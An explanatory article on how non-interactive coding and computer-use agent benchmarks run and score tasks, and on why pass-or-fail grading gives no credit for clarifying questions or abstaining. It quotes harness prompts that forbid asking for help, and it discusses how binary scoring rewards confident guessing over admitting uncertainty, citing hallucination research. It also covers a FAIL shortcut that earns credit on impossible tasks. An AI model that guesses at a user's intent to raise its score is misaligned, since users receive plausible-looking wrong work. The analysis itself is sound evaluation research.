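# Why non-interactive agent benchmarks give no credit for asking clarifying questions

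## How a non-interactive agent benchmark runs and scores

An AI agent is a large language model that works through software, issuing commands and reading the results until it judges the task finished. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In many benchmarks for coding and computer use, the agent gets one written description of the task, and no person or program standing in for a person can add information during the run. These benchmarks are called non-interactive. If the description is unclear, the agent has nobody to ask, and the scoring gives no credit for trying.

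The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent. It gives the model instructions and tools, returns the output of each command, and decides when the run ends. A language model on its own only produces text, so the harness determines what that text can do and who it can reach.

### One SWE-bench task, from issue to patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) set a pattern that many later coding benchmarks follow. Its tasks come from GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an "issue". A programmer can propose a fix as a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after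 the human fix, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, is a subset of 500 tasks that software developers checked by hand.

One of the 500 tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, the documentation for a 50-task version of Verified, shows the task field by field. The issue is a complaint that the username box on Django's login form has lost its "maxlength" attribute, the HTML that stops a browser from accepting more than a set number of characters. It names the earlier change that caused the problem and links to two discussions. The agent gets this text and no other account of what the user wants.

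The harness then starts a container, an isolated Linux system, with the Django code as it was before the human fix. The agent's only tool runs shell commands. On each turn, the model writes a command, the harness runs it, and the model reads the output. The agent can search for the login form, open the file, edit it and run Django's existing tests. By default, EvalScope allows 250 turns and 60 seconds per command.

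The limit isn't in the issue, but an existing test in the repository checks that the username field has a maximum length of 254 by default. The human fix passes the field's length on to the HTML attribute. An agent that explores the repository will find the number, so its absence from the issue does no harm here.

When the agent considers the work finished, it prints an agreed marker followed by its patch, a text that lists the lines to add and remove. In a small harness called mini-SWE-agent, a run ends either when the agent submits or when the run hits its limit on cost or steps (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). The maintainers of SWE-bench use this harness to compare language models on equal terms. The research organisation Epoch AI has its own set-up, described in its *SWE-bench Verified*. It cuts off network access and deletes any code history from after the issue, because that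 history contains the human solution. Each turn, it also shows the model how much of its token budget remains (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A model that overruns the budget has to submit its work as it stands.

### The hidden tests and the score

According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the grader receives three fields for each task: the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch. It installs a clean copy of the code from before the human fix, adds the tests from that fix's pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply cleanly, the grader tries to repair it, and the task scores 0 if the repair fails.

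The agent never sees these tests, which is why they go by the name of hidden tests. They come in two kinds:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in. They check that the patch solves the problem in the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed before the fix and have to go on passing. They check that the patch has not broken something else.

The Django task has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 77 pass-to-pass tests. One of the 2 fail-to-pass tests was already in Django's test file, and the pull request added a line to it that requires the "maxlength" attribute to equal 254. Jimenez and colleagues report that the typical SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test, which decides whether the patch solves the issue, and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

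To resolve a SWE-bench task, a patch must pass all of the specified tests. According to the source code that the maintainers publish in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the grader labels a patch "partial" if it passes some of the fail-to-pass tests and breaks nothing, but marks the task as resolved only if the label is "full". Every task starts as unresolved and stays that way if the patch is missing.

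So each task yields one bit. Write *y*ᵢ = 1 if the agent resolves task *i* and *y*ᵢ = 0 otherwise. The published score over *N* tasks is the mean of these bits:

score = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *N*

The percentage of tasks an agent resolves is called the resolve rate on SWE-bench and usually the pass rate elsewhere. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so each is worth 0.2 percentage points, and an agent that resolves 400 scores 80%. Binary grading gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for everything else.

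### A computer-use task

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a similar test for ordinary desktop software, with 369 tasks in programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the Thunderbird mail client. One task asks the agent to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser (cookies are small records that a website uses to recognise a returning visitor).

The harness starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, from a saved snapshot and opens the files and windows the task requires. The agent reads the instruction and views the screen as a screenshot, a text list of its elements, or both. It replies with a short piece of Python code that moves the mouse, clicks or types. The harness executes the code and returns the new state of the screen. In the 2024 experiments, this cycle ran for at most 15 steps. A script then fetches the cookie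 data from the virtual machine and checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone. The steps the agent took do not affect the result. Other tasks have other checks, such as whether a spreadsheet contains the right table. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions in all.

OSWorld's reward can take any value from 0 to 1, which allows partial credit. Besides using the mouse and keyboard, the agent can take three special actions, WAIT, DONE and FAIL, none of which sends a message to anyone. The agent uses FAIL to declare a task impossible. This earns credit on the 30 of 369 tasks that are impossible, for example because they ask for a feature that the program does not have, and earns nothing on the other 339.

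### Many turns with a computer, none with a person

Xie and colleagues present OSWorld as an interactive environment, and EvalScope describes the Django task as part of a "multi-turn agent loop". Both descriptions are accurate, but they can mislead because the agent interacts only with a computer. In 250 steps, it can learn a great deal from the computer, such as what the code does or which test fails. But it hears from the person who wrote the issue only once, before the first step, so it can't later learn what that person had in mind unless somebody wrote that down in the repository.

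The human programmers worked under different conditions. A GitHub issue is open to comments, and people can use them to ask what the reporter meant. Jimenez and colleagues collected the comments that came before the first version of each fix, because they expected to find suggestions there for whoever was doing the work. They stored them in a separate field for hints and did not use them in their experiments. (For the Django task the hint is two words long: "Regression test.")

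Several kinds of behaviour serve no purpose when no user can reply, and they are easy to confuse with one another. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old log files from a server.

A **clarifying question** asks the user about what they want when the agent cannot find the answer in its environment. "How old is old?" is a clarifying question if nothing on the server answers it, but "Where are the log files?" is not, because the agent can look for them. Asking for the length limit in the Django task would not have been a clarifying question either, because the answer was in the code.

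**Abstention** means declining to give an answer or a solution. For example, an agent reports that it cannot tell which files the user means and leaves them all where they are. It expects no reply, and the task ends. Submitting an empty patch on SWE-bench amounts to an abstention. So does answering FAIL on OSWorld, although an agent that answers FAIL is also claiming that nobody could do the task.

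**Pausing for approval** is different again, because the agent already knows what to do. For example, an agent that has picked out 200 files older than a year might stop to get permission before deleting them. It needs consent because the step may be hard to undo, but a "yes" gives it no new information about the goal.

An agent can be good at one of these and bad at the others. A cautious agent might request permission for every deletion but never ask what "old" means. Likewise, a benchmark can reward one without rewarding the others. OSWorld gives credit for a correct FAIL, but it has no action that lets an agent ask the user for a missing fact.

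### What the score does not record

A clarifying question is not counted in the resolve rate, because none of the three fields that reach the grader records it. An agent may also end its run with a note that it was unsure which of two behaviours the user wanted and chose the first. A human reviewer would want to read that note, but the grader evaluates only the patch. Harnesses usually log the whole run, so questions and notes are often preserved, but the log is not used to calculate the leaderboard score.

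An agent also gets no credit for stopping before a risky command, and running the command without stopping doesn't lower its score as long as the tests pass at the end.

The score also treats a wrong answer and no answer alike. SWE-bench's summary file counts empty patches separately from patches that failed their tests, but both add nothing to the percentage. Two agents that each resolve 400 of the 500 tasks in Verified both score 80%, even if one submitted broken patches for the remaining 100 and the other submitted no patches for them. The grader's code can flag a failure as probably caused by a broken environment, but the flag is advisory and the task still counts as unresolved.

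A score of 1 also doesn't show how the agent got it. If a description allows two readings and the hidden tests check only one, an agent that picks the right reading at random gets the same credit as an agent that worked it out. It is hard to tell from a score how much of it is due to this kind of luck, but repeated runs give a rough idea of how much chance matters overall. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper on an early coding agent of that name, reports six runs with OpenAI's GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. The resolve rate ranged only from 17.3% to 18.7%. The agent solved about 54 tasks in an average run, but 98 different tasks (32.7%) at least once across the six runs. A pass in a single run is therefore weaker evidence of ability than the steady average suggests. These figures don't measure guessing about what the user wants, because some of the variation is ordinary randomness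 in how a model writes, which is unrelated to unclear instructions.

Sometimes a score is wrong because of an error in the checking. In version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, one task had a faulty environment that left the checking program without the correct answer to compare against. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that agents' pass rate on the task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after it was repaired in version 2.1, because the checker then rejected outputs it had previously accepted.

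### Which benchmarks are in use in late 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that many of the tasks models still failed had faulty tests, and that some of the solutions had appeared in models' training data. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Researchers still study it, and a further audit of its tests, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), refers in its subtitle to "SWE-Bench-Style Benchmarks", which suggests that it now matters as the model for a family of benchmarks. Its official relatives include a multilingual set of 300 tasks from 42 repositories and a multimodal set with screenshots. SWE-bench describes a single evaluation procedure, which sets up the container, applies the patch, runs the tests and determines whether the issue is resolved.

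Newer coding benchmarks take their tasks from new sources, but their results keep much the same form. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) draws on "vibe coding", in which people tell a model what software they want and leave the code to it. A patch must pass both a mechanical check and a quality judgment. Each run still scores 0 or 1, and a run that reaches the 2,700-second limit counts as unresolved. The headline figure is the mean over up to three runs per task. The benchmark also reports how often all three runs succeed, which is a better measure of reliability than the mean.

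Terminal-Bench, now at version 2.1, gives agents tasks such as repairing a damaged code repository or installing Windows 3.11, and reports pass rates. OSWorld is still a standard benchmark for computer use. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes it as a static set of 369 tasks, each with a fixed machine snapshot, goal and checking script.

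## What happens when an agent asks a question during the test

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a Python parser that crashes on damaged files. The parser could reasonably return None and let the program continue, or raise a clear error, which stops the program unless other code catches it. Nothing in the repository shows which behavior is wanted, and the hidden tests accept only one. So the agent writes "Should the parser return None or raise an error?" and stops.

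When an agent asks a question, the harness has to handle it, because a language model stays idle until the harness calls it again. The response depends more on the harness than on the benchmark. For the same SWE-bench task, one harness sends a canned reply and another returns an error message.

### OpenHands: a canned reply

OpenHands is an open-source platform for coding agents that also runs benchmarks. *Evaluation Harness*, its guide to adding a benchmark, describes how the platform handles each action an agent takes. If the action is executable, such as a shell command, OpenHands runs it and returns the output. If the action isn't executable, OpenHands calls a function named `user_response_fn` and gives the agent the function's output in place of a user's reply. According to the guide, this typically happens when the agent "wants to communicate or ask for clarification".

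The guide prints an example of such a function from the SWE-bench evaluation. It works like this:

1. The function puts together a fixed text of three lines. The first asks the agent to continue "on whatever approach you think is suitable". The second explains how to finish: send the answer to the user in a message, then run an exit command. The third reads "IMPORTANT: YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP."
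2. It goes through the history of the run and counts the messages that came from the user's side.
3. If it finds fewer than two, it returns the three lines as they are.
4. If it finds two or more, it adds a fourth line, which offers the agent a way to give up by running the exit command.

With no user present, the messages on the user's side are the function's own earlier replies and perhaps the task description, so it is a little unclear when the offer to give up comes. According to a comment in the code, it comes on the agent's third attempt to talk to the user. That is correct if only the replies count, because the history contains two replies by then. If OpenHands also logs the task description as a user message, the offer comes with the second question.

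The function counts messages but doesn't read the agent's latest one, so "Should the parser return None or raise an error?" gets the same three lines as "I have fixed the parser." Those lines are an odd mixture because they have to serve an agent that is finished, one that is stuck and one that has a question.

The first line doesn't help an agent that has asked a question, and can mislead it. If a real user replied "whatever approach you think is suitable", the agent could fairly conclude that None and an error were equally acceptable. But this reply comes from a function that has no information about the parser, and the hidden tests accept only one of the two. An agent that takes the reply at face value will wrongly believe that either is acceptable.

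Giving up doesn't help either. An agent that gives up uses the same exit command as one that succeeds, and in the guide's workflow the evaluation runs however the agent's run ended. The task scores 0 unless the code the agent left happens to pass the tests.

Each question also uses one iteration of the loop, which repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a maximum number of iterations. The guide's sample command sets that maximum at 10, so each question would use a tenth of the iterations allowed. Benchmark authors choose their own limit, and most coding tasks need a much higher one.

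The ban on asking belongs to this one function and not to the platform. OpenHands tells benchmark authors to write a response function that suits their benchmark, and an author could write one that looks up an answer. The instructions can change as well. The agent in OpenHands' example is of a type called CodeAct, and *TOM-SWE* (2025), a paper on coding agents that build up a picture of what their user wants, gives CodeAct agents the opposite instruction. Its prompt encourages them to message the user and lists "asking for clarification" among the purposes, and it promises the opportunity to do so at any time before the agent declares the task finished. The same kind of agent can therefore work under a ban in one test and an invitation in another. (OpenHands' guide is also showing its age. Its sample configuration names a Claude model from October 2024, so the function it prints may differ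 from the one in current use.)

### mini-SWE-agent: an error message

mini-SWE-agent, the harness that SWE-bench's maintainers use, has no way to receive a user's reply. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026) describes bash, the standard Linux shell, as the harness's only tool.

*MiniSWE-Agent Scaffold* (plmsmile, 2026), a post on a programmer's blog, reproduces the code and prompts of version 2 of MiniSWE-Agent. When the model replies, the harness extracts the tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command. If it finds none, it raises a format error without looking at the text of the reply. The parser question contains no command, so it fails this check. The harness then adds a message to the conversation in the role normally used for the user. The message is headed "Tool call error" and says "No tool calls found in the response." It also explains how to call bash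 correctly and tells an agent that has finished to see the first message for instructions on submitting. After adding this message, the harness continues the loop.

The task prompt requires at least one bash call in every response, so the agent has been warned. This rule was still in place in October 2026. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), which tests whether coding agents follow a project's own policies, rewrote parts of the standard SWE-bench prompt but kept this requirement.

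Version 1 worked much the same way, but it looked for commands in the text of the reply and required exactly one. Gulati shows that its system prompt included the warning "failure to follow these rules will cause your response to be rejected." A reply with no command or with two raised the format error. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, the developers' tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, gives a short version of the error message, which opens with "Your output was malformated" and asks for exactly one action. The tutorial introduces the message as a reminder for models, especially weaker ones, that don't format their commands properly, and it doesn't mention clarifying questions. A question triggers the error only because the program searches for commands and handles a question the same way as a badly formatted command.

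A format error harms the agent less than a misleading reply would, because the error message doesn't suggest that either version of the parser will do. The message also doesn't forbid questions as such. An agent can avoid the error by putting its question in the same reply as a command, but no person will see the question. The prompt asks for some reasoning text with every command, and the harness accepts whatever that text contains. If the agent writes "Should the parser return None or raise an error?" and adds a command that lists the files, it gets a list of files. If it puts the question inside a command, using the shell's `echo`, the shell prints the question back.

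A user can interrupt the agent, but the agent has no command for getting the user's attention. The code of version 2 includes an interruption for when "the user interrupts the agent", which is useful to a programmer who wants to correct the agent while it works, but nobody is there to do this during a benchmark run.

A rejected question uses one call to the model. If the rejected reply counts as a step, it also uses one of the 250 steps EvalScope allows by default. mini-SWE-agent sends the full message history with each new call, so the question and the resulting error add a small number of tokens to every later step.

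### Inspect and Terminal-Bench: use your best judgement

Inspect is a general framework for testing AI models, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes a ready-made Inspect agent that benchmark authors can start from. This agent works in a loop until the model calls a tool named `submit`. If the model replies without calling any tool, as it does when it asks about the parser, Inspect sends a default message: "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." The message also reminds the model to call `submit` if it believes it has finished.

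This message is friendlier than the OpenHands text because it contains no ban, but it has the same defect. To an agent that has just asked which of two behaviours the user wants, "use your best judgement" reads as permission to choose. UK AISI intended the message for models that say they will call a tool and then don't, which it describes as typically an oversight, and the message suits that case well.

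If the submit tool is switched off, the agent by default terminates as soon as the model stops calling tools. The run then ends with the question about the parser, and scoring begins with the parser unrepaired. This design is sensible in ordinary use, because it hands the conversation back to a person who can answer and start the next round. In a test without a person, asking the question ends the attempt.

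Inspect also lets an author allow several attempts instead of the default one, which partly replaces asking. The model learns that its first submission was wrong and may try again. An agent whose None version is rejected can then submit the version with an error. With only two possibilities, the rejection gives the agent the same information as an answer would have. Retrying works less well when there are many possibilities, or when the agent cannot tell which part of its work was wrong.

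A benchmark author can let the agent ask real questions. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* lists a tool called Intervention that lets the model ask the user questions or send notifications. The author has to include it, and the sample agent in the documentation has only a shell and a text editor. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, the author can also replace the default message with a function that decides on each turn whether the run continues and what text the model receives. Such a function could pass the question to a simulated user, a program that holds the missing information and answers in place of a person.

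On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, what happens when an agent asks a question depends largely on configuration. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* uses Terminal-Bench 2 to demonstrate an option that lets a person attach to a running agent from a second terminal window. Inspect delivers the person's message at the start of the agent's next turn and records every intervention in the transcript. Someone watching when the agent asked its question could therefore answer "raise an error". The record matters because scores from runs with human help aren't comparable with scores from runs without it. Without this option, the ready-made agent in its default form would get the best-judgement message in reply to the same question.

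Being able to send a question doesn't help an agent unless someone answers. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated workplace, agents can send chat messages as part of their ordinary work. One agent had to deal with some invoices and wasn't sure which of the company's rules applied. It read the email, the chat and the calendar, ran searches, and put three questions to the workspace, but found no clarification. After looking up the 13 invoices, it sent a chat message asking which rule to use. The harness didn't reject the message or tell the agent to stop asking. The agent then spent three more calls re-reading the chat, the email and the invoices, which looks very much like checking for a reply. The paper prints this as one of three failed runs.

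### OSWorld: a ban on questions and credit for giving up

On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, an agent might ask whether to leave a spreadsheet's empty cells blank or fill them with zeros. One way to deal with such questions is to forbid them, as *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of how computer-use agents recover from mistakes, does. The system prompt it prints for its Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent includes the line "DO NOT ask users for clarification during task execution" and another instructing the agent always to take action with the tools it has.

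OpenHands sends its canned reply only after an agent has sent a message, so the log shows how often the agent tried to ask. A ban in the system prompt applies before the first step, so a model that follows its instructions well will ask no questions, even if it would have asked a real user. Researchers therefore can't use that log to measure how inclined the model is to ask. But the ban is one team's choice, and another team that runs OSWorld can leave it out of the prompt.

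Leaving it out would not create anyone to ask. OSWorld's only special actions are WAIT, DONE and FAIL, and this causes trouble for models that come with an action for contacting the user. UI-TARS, a computer-use model from ByteDance, is one of them. deep-diver (2025) summarises its list of actions, in which CallUser "requests user intervention" and stands alongside clicking, typing and waiting. Whoever connects UI-TARS to OSWorld has to convert CallUser into something that OSWorld recognises, and each option has a different effect on the score:

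- As WAIT, the call uses up a step, and the agent gets the screen back with no answer on it. In the 2024 experiments, with their limit of 15 steps, that was 7% of the run.
- As DONE, the call ends the run, and the checking script examines whatever the agent has produced so far.
- As FAIL, the call ends the run with a declaration that the task is impossible.

Under the last conversion, a model that called for help on one of OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks would get full marks without having recognized that the task was impossible.

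The credit for FAIL is an exception to the rule that stopping earns nothing. In the set-up of *Lost in Recovery*, the agent triggers the fail action by writing [INFEASIBLE] anywhere in its reply. An agent that did only this on all 369 tasks would score 8.1%. The exception rarely covers unclear tasks, because they are usually possible. The agent can easily produce either blank cells or zeros. It just doesn't know which the user prefers, and it can't truthfully report that as an impossibility.

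Other benchmarks reward a kind of stopping that is closer to communication. *WorkArena++* (2024), which tests agents on office work in a web browser, has 104 tasks with impossible instructions, such as filling in a form field that does not exist. The agent must notify the user of the problem in a chat. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), the prompt asks the agent to judge before it starts whether it has the tools for the task, and to reply with the word STOP if one is missing. The scoring also accepts equivalent wording, such as a statement that the required tool is not available. This is more forgiving than mini-SWE-agent, which does not accept a reply without a command, whatever its wording.

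*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents act on things that aren't there. Its impossible scenarios always leave the agent a reasonable alternative, such as reporting the problem or messaging the user. A judge rates the agent's reasoning and action from 0 to 2, so a sensible message can earn credit. The paper observes that most existing benchmarks select tasks to be feasible, which explains why such credit is rare. It also reports that agents often continue despite clear signs that the goal is unreachable.

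All of these tests reward the agent for noticing an obstacle: a missing field, a missing tool, or a product that nobody sells. The parser task has no obstacle, so an agent could do well on all of these tests and still never ask a user which of two possible results they want.

### Why the maintainers do it

OpenHands uses its response function to make the agent's runs consistent and to prevent the agent from "getting stuck waiting for human input". The second reason is hard to argue with, because people may leave 500 tasks running overnight, and an unanswered question could otherwise stall a task indefinitely.

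Lieret and colleagues have the same worry about the software around the model. Many command-line programs need input from a person, such as pagers, which show a long text one screen at a time and wait for a keypress. Their tutorial turns such features off so that the agent doesn't get stuck. The SWE-bench prompt for mini-SWE-agent likewise warns against text editors that need user input and recommends flags such as `-y`, which answers "yes" to a program's confirmation requests in advance. The designers try to remove every point where a run might wait for a human, and a question from the model is another such point.

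These reasons justify an automatic reply, but not an empty one or one that forbids further questions. A function that returned a stored answer about the parser would be just as quick and would give the same answer in every run. The obstacle is that somebody would have to work out in advance what agents might ask about each task and write down what the user wanted. A fixed text needs no such preparation and can be used for every task in the benchmark.

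The table shows what a question, or in OSWorld's case a declaration that the task is impossible, leads to in the harnesses described above.

| Outcome | Harness | What the agent gets | Cost in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canned reply | OpenHands, with its SWE-bench example function; Inspect's ready-made agent, with the submit tool on | A fixed text that urges it to continue | One turn for each question |
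| Error message | mini-SWE-agent | A notice that its reply contained no command | One model call for each question |
| Run ends | Inspect's ready-made agent, with the submit tool off | No reply; scoring begins | All remaining steps |
| Credit for declaring infeasibility | OSWorld | No reply; full credit on 30 tasks and 0 on the other 339 | One step to declare it, then all remaining steps |

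## The case that pass-or-fail scoring rewards guessing over asking

Critics of non-interactive benchmarks argue that pass-or-fail scoring teaches agents to guess instead of asking. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) write in *ClarEval*, a benchmark of how well coding agents ask questions, that current benchmarks "inadvertently encourage agents to 'guess' user intent to maximize pass rates". They did not test this claim. Their experiments measure the questions agents ask when told to ask, but a test would have to compare agents developed with and without pass-or-fail scores.

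Much of the claim follows from the scoring rule and needs no experiment. The argument comes from research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods with confidence.

### Why "I don't know" never pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why hallucinations persist in the newest models. The first is statistical. A model that learns to imitate text will produce some false statements even if everything in its training text is true. The second is how models are tested. A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question guesses anyway, because a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn a point. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are always tested this way. If model A admits when it is unsure, and model B is the same except that it always guesses, B will get the higher score, although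 most people would rather rely on A.

To make this precise, take a prompt such as a GitHub issue. Let *R* be the finite set of plausible responses to it, and let *A* be the responses in *R* that are abstentions, such as "I don't know". A grader *g* gives each response *r* a score *g*(*r*). Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it meets two conditions:

- The scores it gives are 0 and 1, and at least one response gets a 1.
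- Every abstention gets a 0.

The test-taker knows the prompt, the possible responses and that the grader is binary, but not which responses earn the point. A probability distribution *ρ* over binary graders represents this uncertainty. In the parser example, *ρ* might put half its weight on graders that accept only code returning None and half on graders that accept only code raising an error.

Observation 1 in the paper states that, whatever the distribution *ρ*, no abstention is among the responses with the highest expected score:

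*A* ∩ argmax*ᵣ* E[*g*(*r*)] = ∅

Here argmax*ᵣ* stands for the set of responses with the highest expected score, and E is the average over graders drawn from *ρ*. The proof is short:

1. An abstention gets 0 from every binary grader, so its expected score is 0.
2. Every binary grader gives a 1 to some response, and that response can't be an abstention.
3. For each response, take the probability that it earns a 1, and add these probabilities up. The sum is at least the probability that some response earns a 1, which is 1.
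4. The sum has finitely many terms, so at least one of them is above 0. The response it belongs to has a positive expected score, which beats every abstention.

The proof is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say, but it assumes so little that it holds for any model with any tools. A model that can search the web still does better by guessing when the search turns up nothing, and so does a coding agent that has read the whole repository without learning what the parser should return.

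SWE-bench meets both conditions, since the human fix earns a 1 and an empty patch earns a 0.

The value of a guess varies a lot between tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) compares four older benchmarks. On the two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, guessing beats declining even for a model with no idea of the answer, since a random pick among four options is right a quarter of the time. On HumanEval (short programming exercises) and GSM8K (school mathematics), the model has to write the answer itself, so guessing has a real advantage only if the model has some idea of what is right. The same is true of software patches. Random text will almost never fix a bug, but an agent that has narrowed the parser's behaviour down to two options knows more than enough to benefit from guessing.

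### How common this scoring is

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten evaluations from popular leaderboards. Nine of them, including SWE-bench, use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' chats from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4 under its instructions, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could well score below a partly invented answer.

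The survey's sample of ten evaluations is small, and nine of them test a model's answers to questions or written instructions. Only SWE-bench involves the kind of work that coding agents do. The survey is therefore good evidence about language-model tests in general but weak evidence about agent benchmarks, although the way SWE-bench's grader works confirms the survey's entry for it.

A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report a case in which the effect shows up in real scores. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA:

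| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, despite answering more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. When the prompt told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, but it also raised its rate of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%, which an accuracy score doesn't reflect.

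### From abstaining to asking

Both versions of the paper list requests for clarification among the responses that earn no credit under binary grading, but neither proves anything about an agent that asks a question and then carries on working. Their argument is about abstaining, and extending it to asking requires care for a reason that Kalai and colleagues mention. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, nothing in the prompt shows that the answer is wrong. The 2025 paper defines an error by the prompt and the response alone, so it leaves out cases like this one and the parser, in which the answer depends on context that only the user has.

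Observation 1 covers hidden context of this kind, because the distribution *ρ* can represent doubt about which reading the hidden tests check. But the model can't represent the benefit of asking, since every response in it is final and brings in no new information. A real question is useful because the reply rules out one of the two readings before the agent commits to an answer.

Four quantities are enough to fill the gap:

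- *p* is the chance that the agent passes if it guesses what the user wants.
- *q* is the chance that it passes once a user has answered its question.
- *k* is the cost of interrupting the user, in the same units as *p* and *q*.
- *d* is the chance of passing that the agent loses by spending steps on the question.

With a user present, guessing is worth *p* and asking is worth *q* − *k*, so the agent should ask whenever *q* − *p* is greater than *k*. In a non-interactive benchmark, guessing is still worth *p*. If the harness responds to a question with a canned reply or an error message and the run continues, the agent still has to guess, but with fewer steps left, so asking is worth *p* − *d*. If the question ends the run, asking is worth 0 unless the unfinished code already passes, which is unlikely.

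Neither of the benchmark's values depends on *q*, so a question earns nothing however much an answer would have helped. As long as *d* is at least 0, asking can never beat guessing.

Suppose the two readings in the parser example are equally likely, and the agent correctly implements whichever one it picks 90% of the time. If code for the wrong reading always fails, a guess passes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. If a user answers a clarifying question first, the agent passes 90% of the time. Asking therefore raises the user's chance of getting correct code by 45 percentage points, with the minor inconvenience of replying, but adds nothing to the benchmark score.

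The same arithmetic shows when an agent should leave the user alone. If 95% of users would want None, guessing None passes 85.5% of the time, and a question adds only 4.5 points, which few people would consider worth an interruption. Critics can therefore accept an agent that rarely asks. They object that the benchmark gives a question worth 45 points the same value as one worth 4.5.

Li and colleagues' results give one measured, though extreme, pair of values for *p* and *q*. They made clear programming problems unclear by leaving out the goal, leaving out technical requirements, or replacing an exact term with a vague one such as "clean up". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed 89.02% of the tasks when it had the missing information and 8.94% when it worked from the unclear version. The pass rate was lowest for vague terms, at 6.71%, compared with 9.76% for missing goals and 10.37%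 for missing requirements. They corrected mismatched function names in the code for the unclear tasks, so tests looking for a different name don't explain the gap.

The gap is probably much wider than it would be on ordinary work. Reviewers kept an unclear task only if nobody could solve it without making assumptions. A typical bug report gives a programmer more information, and the surrounding code often supplies what is missing.

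### Fifty unclear tasks out of 500

The effect on a leaderboard score depends on how many tasks are unclear and on what the agent does after asking. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, and 50 of them are unclear like the parser task. If every agent resolves 90% of the 450 clear tasks, each resolves 405 of them. The 50 and the 90% are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

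| What the agent does on the 50 unclear tasks | Expected passes on them | Score on all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 22.5 | 85.5% |
| Asks, and the run ends | 0 | 81.0% |
| Asks, gets a canned reply and then guesses, with *d* = 2 points | 21.5 | 85.3% |
| Asks a user who answers | 45 | 90.0% |

An agent that stops to ask on each of the 50 tasks loses 22.5 expected passes, or 4.5 percentage points. Luck would typically change the guesser's result by about 3.5 passes, so a loss this large would usually show in the score.

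The third row weakens the critics' case. In a harness that keeps the run going, the agent in this example loses one pass in 500 tasks, or 0.2 points. The loss may be smaller under a limit of 250 steps and larger under a limit of 10 or 15. So the heavy penalty applies mainly to agents that stop working when they ask. For other agents, the problem is that asking a good question gives them no advantage over an agent that never noticed the second reading.

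The table also leaves out what the user receives. Of the guesser's 50 patches, 25 on average implement the wrong reading. Each of those may look finished, and the user has to discover the mistake. The agent that stopped to ask gives the user 50 questions and no patches. On those tasks the guesser scores 22.5 and the agent that asked scores 0. That ranking is right for a user who can easily check the work and throw away the failures, but wrong for one who would merge all 50 patches and discover the mistakes later.

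### Where the argument fails

The rule that asking never beats guessing holds only if *d* is at least 0, and sometimes a question leaves the agent better off.

Asking a question can help an agent pass if, for example, its run has stalled. If the question gets a canned reply, an agent that would otherwise have given up gets another turn and may go on to solve the task. Any other message would have had the same effect.

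Writing the question down may also help the model think. Language models reason by producing text, and an agent that has written "None or an error?" may then check how the project's other parsers handle damaged files. That would raise its chance of passing above *p*. But the agent could get the same benefit by writing the question in its private reasoning and running a command in the same turn, so this benefit doesn't give it a reason to ask anyone.

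Observation 1 covers only graders that give every abstention a 0. It therefore doesn't apply to OSWorld, which gives credit for declaring an impossible task infeasible.

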